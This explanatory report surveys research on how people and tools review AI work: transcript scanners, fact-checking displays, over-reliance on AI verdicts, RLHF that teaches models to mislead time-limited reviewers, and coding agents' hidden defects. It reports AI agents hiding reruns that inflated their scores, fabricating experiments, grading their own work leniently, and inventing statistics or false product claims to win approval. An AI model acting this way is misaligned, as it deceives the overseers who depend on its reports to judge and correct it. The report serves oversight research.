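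Part of the reported improvement came from repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, even if the method is worthless. A reader who knows how many runs there were can allow for this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measures, while Sol did not mention them in its own. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

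Owen and Bye do not think the write-ups were directly untrue. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the record might have passed most of them, because the problem was what the write-ups left out. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The difference hardly matters to the reader, because selective reporting misleads just as much without any intent to deceive. Training that rewards convincing answers could produce such reporting.

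Newer models did not disclose any more about where their ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra got the best score in the test by partly rebuilding the human technique, which had probably been in its training data. It searched the starting code for the technique's name but did not mention the technique in its write-up.

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and submitted their code and working files with the manuscripts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of the 135 manuscripts passed the research integrity check. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), some manuscripts described experiments that had never taken place, and others gave figures that differed from the logs. The agents' accounts of their own shortcomings were little help, because reviewers found 58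 of 64 self-assessments too lenient.

A paper failed if it missed even one criterion. Fable 5 met about two-thirds of the integrity criteria, but none of its papers passed. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed, so its lead over the other agents may come partly from scoring work like its own more favorably.

A judge who had the working files could see these flaws, but someone with only the manuscript has much less evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites audits by Luo and colleagues of AI-written research, about half of which had hidden methodological failures. The audits were right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with files from the research process. If the auditors favoured neither verdict, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 without the files and 1.8 with them.

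### Searching the transcripts

Access to the log helps reviewers only if they can find the relevant part. According to the AI research lab Transluce, a single agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to search many transcripts for a kind of behaviour and shows the user the passages where it occurs.

On InterCode, a set of coding tasks, Docent showed that GPT-4o had been trying to use software packages missing from its environment. After Transluce added them, the share of tasks GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. Anyone who had seen only the first score would have blamed the model for failures caused by the missing packages.

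The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found a similar problem in 6,390 transcripts of nine models each making ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. The usual summary of such a test is the share of tasks a model solves at least once, which doesn't show why it failed the others. Staff read a sample of failed attempts, then analysed the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and finally used keywords and language models to search some of them for particular behaviours.

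One model's low score, which looked like a lack of skill, was partly due to refusals. The model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, about 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers.

In the three-stage example, a scanner of this kind would read the log directly, bypassing the notes, the draft and the report. If it found 80% of the flaws in the log, the reader would learn of 80% instead of 51%. Combining its findings with the report would raise that to about 90%, if the flaws the scanner missed were unrelated to those the report left out. The scanner also has no stake in whether the work is approved, unless perhaps the same model did the work.

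Whether real scanners are that good depends on what they look for. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared scanners with human graders using the F1 score, which is high only when a scanner finds most of the flaws and most of its flags are right. The best scanner, which looked for guessing, scored 0.74 out of 1. The worst, which looked for failures of the agent's tools, scored 0.14 and barely distinguished affected transcripts from unaffected ones.

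Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, report that scanners show promising results on explicit signs of cheating but have less success with subtle ones. In their example, a keyword search for refusals missed models that refused in other words. They recommend checking scanners against human judgment, which the Institute had not done for the scans in its review. A reader who sees "no problems found" from an untested scanner doesn't know how reliable that summary is.

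There is some evidence that people judge better with an assistant that cites its sources. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. With an assistant that cited the relevant passages, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. But the assistant was summarising other people's documents, not its own work. The evidence is weaker for agents' records, since HANSEL's links to web pages saved time without clearly helping people catch more errors.

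The accounts of Docent and of the Institute's review show that analysts using these methods found serious problems. Neither account compares readers with and without the tool on transcripts whose flaws were already known, so hit rates and false alarm rates can't be calculated from them. A fair comparison would give both groups the same amount of time, include sound transcripts as well as flawed ones, and use flaws that the readers had no reason to search for. The Institute's staff knew to count refusals because they had first read some of the transcripts themselves.

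## Fact-checkers shown different parts of an AI assistant's findings

An AI assistant that checks another system's answer searches for sources, picks out passages, reasons about whether they support the answer, and gives a verdict. The review screen can show all of this, only the verdict, or only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared nine such displays at Google DeepMind, using the same assistant and the same answers.

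Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not fully check unaided. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes its set-up as a sandwich, in which the raters are weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, and the assistant is weaker than the experts it is meant to help the raters match.

Participants judged whether a single sentence in an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

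The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

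### Dividing the sentences by confidence

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. A group of 475 unassisted people from an online pool averaged 75.1% individually and reached 80.6% by majority vote. But people did better than the AI where its runs disagreed with one another. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the other 1,638 to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct judgments than the AI made alone.

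This division works only if low confidence indicates likely errors and people don't fail on the same items as the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions from eight collections. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items. On three tests of spotting deception, the AI's confidence was no help in choosing which answers to hand over, with an area under the curve of about 0.5 (a d′ of about zero).

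Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, which may flatter it slightly.

### Nine displays of the same check

The 280 hard sentences are a severe test for an assistant, because its verdicts on them are worse than the judgments of the people it is supposed to help. Jain and colleagues assigned about 72 people to each of ten groups, one of which had no assistance. Eight groups saw different selections from five parts of the assistant's report:

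- Search results are the queries, links and short extracts.
- Evidence is the quotes the assistant selected, always with the search results.
- Reasoning is the list of claims and an explanation of how the evidence bears on each, always with the evidence.
- The verdict is "accurate" or "inaccurate". With the reasoning, each claim has a verdict too.
- Confidence is a figure such as "low (65%)".

The last group saw a "debate", two reports that argued for opposite verdicts. All the displays carried warnings that the assistant could be misleading.

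Signal detection theory applies here if a wrong verdict from the AI counts as the flaw to detect. A rater scores a hit by labeling the sentence correctly when the AI is wrong. Labeling it incorrectly when the AI is right counts as a false alarm, because the rater has in effect overruled a sound verdict. The same scoring works for raters who never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | d′ | c |
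|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Search results | about 72% | about 64% | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Evidence and reasoning | 78–83% | 53–57% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | 78–83% | 53–57% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Verdict | 78–83% | 53–57% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | 0.8 | +0.3 |
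| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The ranges and the figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression results and overall accuracies. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

Showing fact-checkers the evidence alone was the only approach that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Compared with no assistance, they correctly judged about 14 more of the 280 sentences where the AI was right and three more where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but cut it from 64% to about 45% where the AI was wrong. Accepting an AI's judgment when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Compared with no assistance, fact-checkers who saw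 this fuller display correctly judged about 25 more sentences where the AI was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong.

The verdict may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy, because no group saw the evidence and the verdict without the reasoning. Where the AI was wrong, the verdict on its own and the reasoning without a verdict each seem to have lowered accuracy by four to eight points, but these drops were not statistically significant. The significant drops came from displays that paired the verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure, so a verdict may persuade people more when something beside it looks like support.

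The debate display did not significantly help or harm fact-checkers, though their overall accuracy with it, 64.9%, was the lowest of all. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the assistant was not trained to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as an oversight method.

### A short message that crowds out a longer one

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning changed the raters' criterion (c) much more than their sensitivity (d′). They became less willing to disagree with the AI but not much better at knowing when they should. Seeing only the evidence increased their sensitivity, with little change in their criterion.

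A verdict could not have helped much on these sentences, however well people used it. It has only two possible values, and it was right 60.5% of the time. If accurate and inaccurate sentences were equally common, learning the verdict would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty about which kind a sentence was. Measured by how well it separates the two kinds, such a verdict has a d′ of about 0.5, and an unassisted rater has about 0.9. If the two were independent, an ideal reader would combine them into

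√(0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.0

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%.

People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict reached 69.8% accuracy, about what they could have achieved by following the verdict alone. Another group reached 73.3% with just the evidence. An ideal reader never does worse with more material, so the raters probably read the quotes less carefully when they also had a verdict. A verdict is quick to read and, like the green check marks on a web agent's list of requirements, looks like the result of an inspection. The 3.5-point gap was not statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

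A second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers made 30% of the details wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the detail, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of why the detail was right or wrong. The researchers told the third group that a different AI had checked the details, but the same model produced both the details and the explanations. They had instructed the model to justify each detail, although it sometimes rejected a wrong one.

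| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | +0.4 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | +0.1 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | +1.2 | 25 seconds |

The rates and d′ values are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures that Irons and colleagues report. Accuracy did not differ significantly (86%, 83% and 81%), and sensitivity barely changed. But people with the explanation missed more than twice as many errors as people with the article. With 30% of answers wrong and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best criterion would have been about +0.5, and the explanation moved people's criterion well above that.

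The three paragraphs were shorter than the article and saved time with little loss of sensitivity, so brevity alone did not cause the missed errors. However, for answers that combined several facts, people did best with the full article. In the DeepMind study, raters took longer with every form of assistance than with none, and longest with bare search results.

Xu's experiment showed a similar but milder pattern. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

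A display that leaves out the verdict can still lack the right evidence. Xu's team also tried splitting each question into smaller ones, some of which people answered. This helped with long reading passages but not with spotting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about the advice but none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

People seem to use evidence when they can see it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that participants in an AI-assisted fact-checking experiment gave the evidence more weight than anything else, with or without an explanation. The paper also reports that placing the evidence beside the AI's answer made people engage with sources much more than the usual links did.

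### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again, with 264 people and more ratings per sentence, to combine it with the division by confidence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. With the AI judging the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the new round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. By a third round, unassisted raters had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the hard sentences. Combining raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts then gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence display, so the evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

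By then, the display with all five parts lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A practised rater can probably find much of the same evidence without help, so the assistant's quotes add little, while its verdict can still draw the rater away from a correct judgment. An interface that helped new reviewers might therefore need retesting on the same people a few months later.

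In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by judging at least 80% of sentences correctly. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong, which suggests that they tried harder. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

Verdicts may also make a second opinion less useful, because several people who read the same wrong verdict are likely to make the same mistake. In the third round, majority voting raised the best combined accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% with the evidence display, but only from 89.0% to 89.2% with all five parts. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

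### When to follow a better judge

One could object that over-reliance is the wrong thing to worry about, because if the AI judges better than the reviewer, resisting its verdict will only lower accuracy. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), for example, 233 participants checked facts with an AI's advice and averaged 66% accuracy, when copying the AI would have given them 70%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when this objection is right. Their participants judged statements as true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability, x, that each was true. Let V(x) be the share of statements with estimate x that people judge correctly. Someone who follows the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who properly weighed the AI's estimate and their own evidence would never do worse,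 so a V(x) below this level means people are overruling the AI too often.

This happened when the AI was confident. People gave too much weight to their own evidence, although they responded to the AI's estimates about as strongly as they should have. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases barely helped.

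When people had to decide every case, however, showing them the estimate significantly improved their accuracy. A signal with only three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. This is compatible with the DeepMind results, which mostly concern sentences where the AI's verdict was little better than a guess.

The best criterion for overruling the AI depends heavily on the AI's error rate. Suppose a reviewer can tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones with a d′ of 0.85, as the unassisted raters could, and that overruling a right verdict is as bad as accepting a wrong one. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the formula gives a best criterion of about 3.5, so she should practically never overrule one. If she judged as the unassisted raters did, she would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 95% if she accepted every verdict. If 39.5% of the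 verdicts are wrong, as on the hard sentences, the best criterion is 0.5, and she should overrule nearly half of the wrong verdicts and about 18% of the right ones.

By this standard, the raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did not over-rely on the AI by much, because their criterion of 0.6 was close to the best one for their sensitivity. Their main problem was that they did not gain the extra sensitivity that the evidence could have given them. But a missed error often does more harm than a needless objection. If it did twice as much harm, the best criterion would be about −0.3, and the same raters would be far too slow to disagree.

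Following the AI's verdict makes sense when the AI is confident, its confidence has proved accurate, and a missed error does no more harm than a false alarm. The source of the verdict also matters, because an agent seeking approval for its own work has an incentive to sound confident. A reviewer who always follows the AI will catch none of its errors, so someone still has to check a sample independently to learn how often confident verdicts are wrong. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes such checks in its rules for releasing an AI's answers or passing them to experts. The rules control the error rate among released answers, and the paper derives a lower bound on the expert effort they require.

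As AI improves, it makes sense to follow it in more cases. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, then estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the best policy would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The statements had settled answers, and the researchers could calibrate the AI's probabilities. The deception tests in Xu's experiment had no such reliable guide to when the AI was wrong.

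In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring said that people count the same evidence twice when both they and the AI have seen it. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that their users are likely to miss, even if this makes the tools less accurate on their own.

### Experts who had already given their ratings

In the DeepMind experiments, people were shown the AI's findings before they decided. Many people choose to work this way. In a small study of fact-checking tools, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 13 of 22 participants let the AI make the first assessment and made the final decision themselves.

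*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reversed the order. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate.

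The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, counting clear disagreement as a catch, and disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about +0.7. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They missed many errors even when the mistakes were obvious and the video was available.

Yet the experts seldom changed their own ratings. They did so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Experts who rejected an AI score were right to keep their own, so the 21% figure does not mean that they failed to act on errors they noticed. A planted error that an expert missed also did no harm if the expert kept their own score. Judging first may have protected the experts, but physicians in the heart-recording experiment did worse if they had committed to a judgment before seeing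 a failing AI's advice.

This caution also meant that the experts made little use of good advice. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. Even this drop may overstate the benefit, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, and no group rated the videos a second time without the AI. When the reference scores were based only on the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

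Some of the AI's comments contained evidence that the experts lacked. In a video on cell division, it identified an error that all 12 experts had missed, which was that the narrator said DNA is copied in the wrong phase. A reviewer can look up a specific claim like this, whereas a low accuracy score gives them only a judgment to agree or disagree with.

Dong and colleagues suggest further review of the ratings where experts disagree with the AI. This would catch some errors that the experts' own scores don't reveal, but it could create a lot of work. If 5% of the AI's ratings were wrong and experts caught them at the rates seen here, fewer than one in five disagreements would involve a rating the AI got wrong.

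## People with minutes to check an answer or a program

People who see an AI-generated image for one second miss flaws that they would find in twenty seconds. Checking a long answer or a program takes minutes, and a reviewer can run out of time even when all the evidence is on the screen. If the reviewer's verdicts help train the AI, its remaining mistakes may be ones that hurried reviewers overlook.

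*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first clear demonstration of this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to make language models more useful. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so its outputs score well. Errors that the raters tend to miss are likely to get past the reward model too.

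### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In the reading task, 35 people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and had the participants judge outputs the model produced before and after RLHF. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

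For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded the model being trained for passing the two easiest tests in the official set, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

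| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, people accepted 24.1 percentage points more of its wrong answers in the first reading set-up and 18.3 points more of its wrong programs, while the share of its outputs that were correct barely changed. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

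Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted a "false positive rate". With flawed work as the signal, it is a miss rate, so greater leniency alone could have raised it. But leniency alone can't explain the results for programs. After the model was trained, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate by 14.4. More lenient reviewers would also have accepted more of the correct programs, so approvals would have risen by more than errors. The false alarm rate (the share of correct programs rejected) must therefore have stayed about the same, while the hit rate (the share of flawed programs caught) fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, which lowers d′ by about 0.5.

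Results were worse in the first reading set-up. After training, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. If about half of the model's answers were right, readers must have rejected roughly half of the right ones and accepted 65% of the wrong ones, which puts d′ below zero.

### How training finds what the check misses

Before training, the model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. One switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and supported it with invented statistics or with quotations picked from the passage. Some of its arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect that a reader could catch only by thinking them through.

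The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely more on tests. One of its wrong programs passed all four tests a reviewer wrote, but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

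All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model submits programs for 100 problems it cannot solve, so all 100 are wrong. Seventy have an obvious flaw, such as a crash on simple input, and a reviewer with ten minutes catches 90% of these. Thirty have a subtle flaw, such as a wrong result for very large numbers, and she catches 10%. She catches 66 programs in all and passes 34, of which 7 have obvious flaws and 27 have subtle ones.

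Training makes the model produce more of whatever passed. If its next 100 wrong programs have obvious and subtle flaws in the same proportion as the wrong programs that passed, about 21 will have obvious flaws and 79 subtle ones, and she will catch 27. After another round of training, she will catch 12 of 100. With a false alarm rate of 10% throughout, her d′ falls from 1.7 to 0.7 and then to 0.1, although her screen, skill and ten-minute limit haven't changed.

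The effect depends on the reviewer's errors following a pattern. If the reviewer missed a third of all flaws at random, no kind of flaw would pass more often than another, so training could not push the model toward the kinds that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic checkers, reports that random checker errors mostly delay learning, whereas wrong answers that a model can learn to get past the checker lead to plateaus or collapse. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each kind of bug in such a checker lets through a recognisable family of wrong answers, which training then amplifies.

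Even choosing among finished outputs can have this effect. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which a checker trained to predict program quality picked the program it scored highest from increasingly large pools. The score of the chosen program kept rising, but its true quality peaked with about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, barely above the 0.079 for a single unselected program. When the researchers instead ran the programs and picked by the results, quality rose to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates.

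### A dispute about the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind the experiment and argue that its set-up was unrealistic. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and to argue for that answer.

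The researchers then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, and they replaced Llama 2 with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but hid the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. Withholding the passage entirely represents some reviewers well, but it is an extreme case, since the people in the team's own study had three minutes with it.

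The repaired experiment fits the example of the 100 unsolvable problems. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its score only by becoming more convincing. Once the model could read the passage and the reward model could check the argument against it, giving the right answer was an effective way to score well. The original reading results therefore show what training does when the evaluator sees almost nothing it could use to check an answer, and they probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

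The criticism is weaker for programming. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also did not repeat the human judgments for either task, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

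A separate experiment also found that approval and usefulness diverged. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given by simulated customers at the end of a conversation. Only the assistant could see each product's features. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of customers' purchases fell below zero, meaning that they would have been better off buying nothing. One trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had that resolution, when none did.

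### Training work to be easier to check

Liang and colleagues largely fixed this by having the simulated customer rate the assistant only after buying something and learning whether it met their needs. This "hindsight" gave the customer evidence that the assistant's sales talk could not alter, and the value of purchases rose along with satisfaction. Participants in an online study also got better results from assistants trained this way. The method needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate, which is easier to get for a television purchase than for a claim about history.

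Another approach trains the model to produce work that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, people with limited time found the solutions harder to evaluate. They therefore trained a large model against a small one that predicts whether a solution is correct. The large model earned rewards for solutions that the small model predicted were correct. These solutions had to be correct when the large model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The small model then learned from both kinds of solution.

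Over successive rounds of training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, even though the training used no human judges. Learning to fool a small model therefore carried over to fooling people. The helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. This preserved accuracy, but the approach has not yet been tested on human readers.

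Both versions depend on problems with known answers. Without them, developers can have someone examine a sample of outputs more thoroughly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training with an automatic checker is in general not enough to reveal the errors it accepts. The score can rise either because the work is improving or because the model is getting better at passing the check. Their correction adds audits that establish whether some of the outputs are correct. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses when the correction was strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward.

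Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was not much better than guessing at spotting their own trained model's wrong programs, though it had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model with a deliberately planted fault.

### Checks that could not expose the defect

In an October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers left 43 of 71 hidden defects in place even though they had no time limit. Each participant worked through six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden defect in another, and had an obvious defect in the third. The hidden defects passed the automatic checks, while the obvious ones failed them and came with a comment that pointed to the problem.

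The researchers recorded prompts, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements to see how attention differed between people who found a silent defect and people who missed it. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch measured heart activity and breathing, neither of which distinguished the three kinds of task or the successes from the failures. Gaze was not a reliable sign of success either. People who resolved a defect had moved their eyes less on average, but this pattern largely disappeared when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures.

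The clearest differences were in how people spent their time. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.1 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it, so these ratings were somewhat informative, but their confidence was high in both cases.

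Most participants had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did more than run the compulsory checks. The researchers followed what happened next:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Any additional check | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A result that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant resolved it after such a check | 26 |

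Two more participants resolved the defect by other means, for a total of 28. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

The billing task shows why such checks fail. The program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the balance should be zero, but the faulty program shows $50. An example without a refund gives the right total whether or not the program is faulty. A test with a cancelled charge also misses the fault, because the program is supposed to ignore cancelled charges. A check that gives the same result for sound and flawed work has a d′ of zero in signal detection terms, and running ten such checks leaves it at zero. Each one still gives a reassuring result, which may be why people who ran them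 felt sure. An AI reviewer with a fixed number of lookups has a similar problem, because it must also decide which checks are worth making.

Nine of twelve participants found the refund error, but only one of twelve found the defect in a timetable program, which merged two classes when one ended just as the other began. Knowing how programs fail seems to help people choose a test. Beginners resolved 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

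Five people produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant. More time or a fuller display would not obviously have helped them, but an interface that showed the expected result beside the actual one might have.

After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had performed in a wider set of tests. In the second round, they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run additional checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the results better. These figures are hit rates and don't measure false alarms, but greater suspicion alone would not be enough to raise them, because participants had to find and repair the specific fault.

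Seeing an obvious failure also seemed to make people briefly more attentive. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this finding is tentative. If it holds, reviewers of a mostly reliable agent will usually be less attentive than they are right after a failure.

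### Twice the code from each developer

In a company, how long reviewers can spend on each piece of work depends on how much work arrives. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

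The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company coped mostly by using software to do the reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

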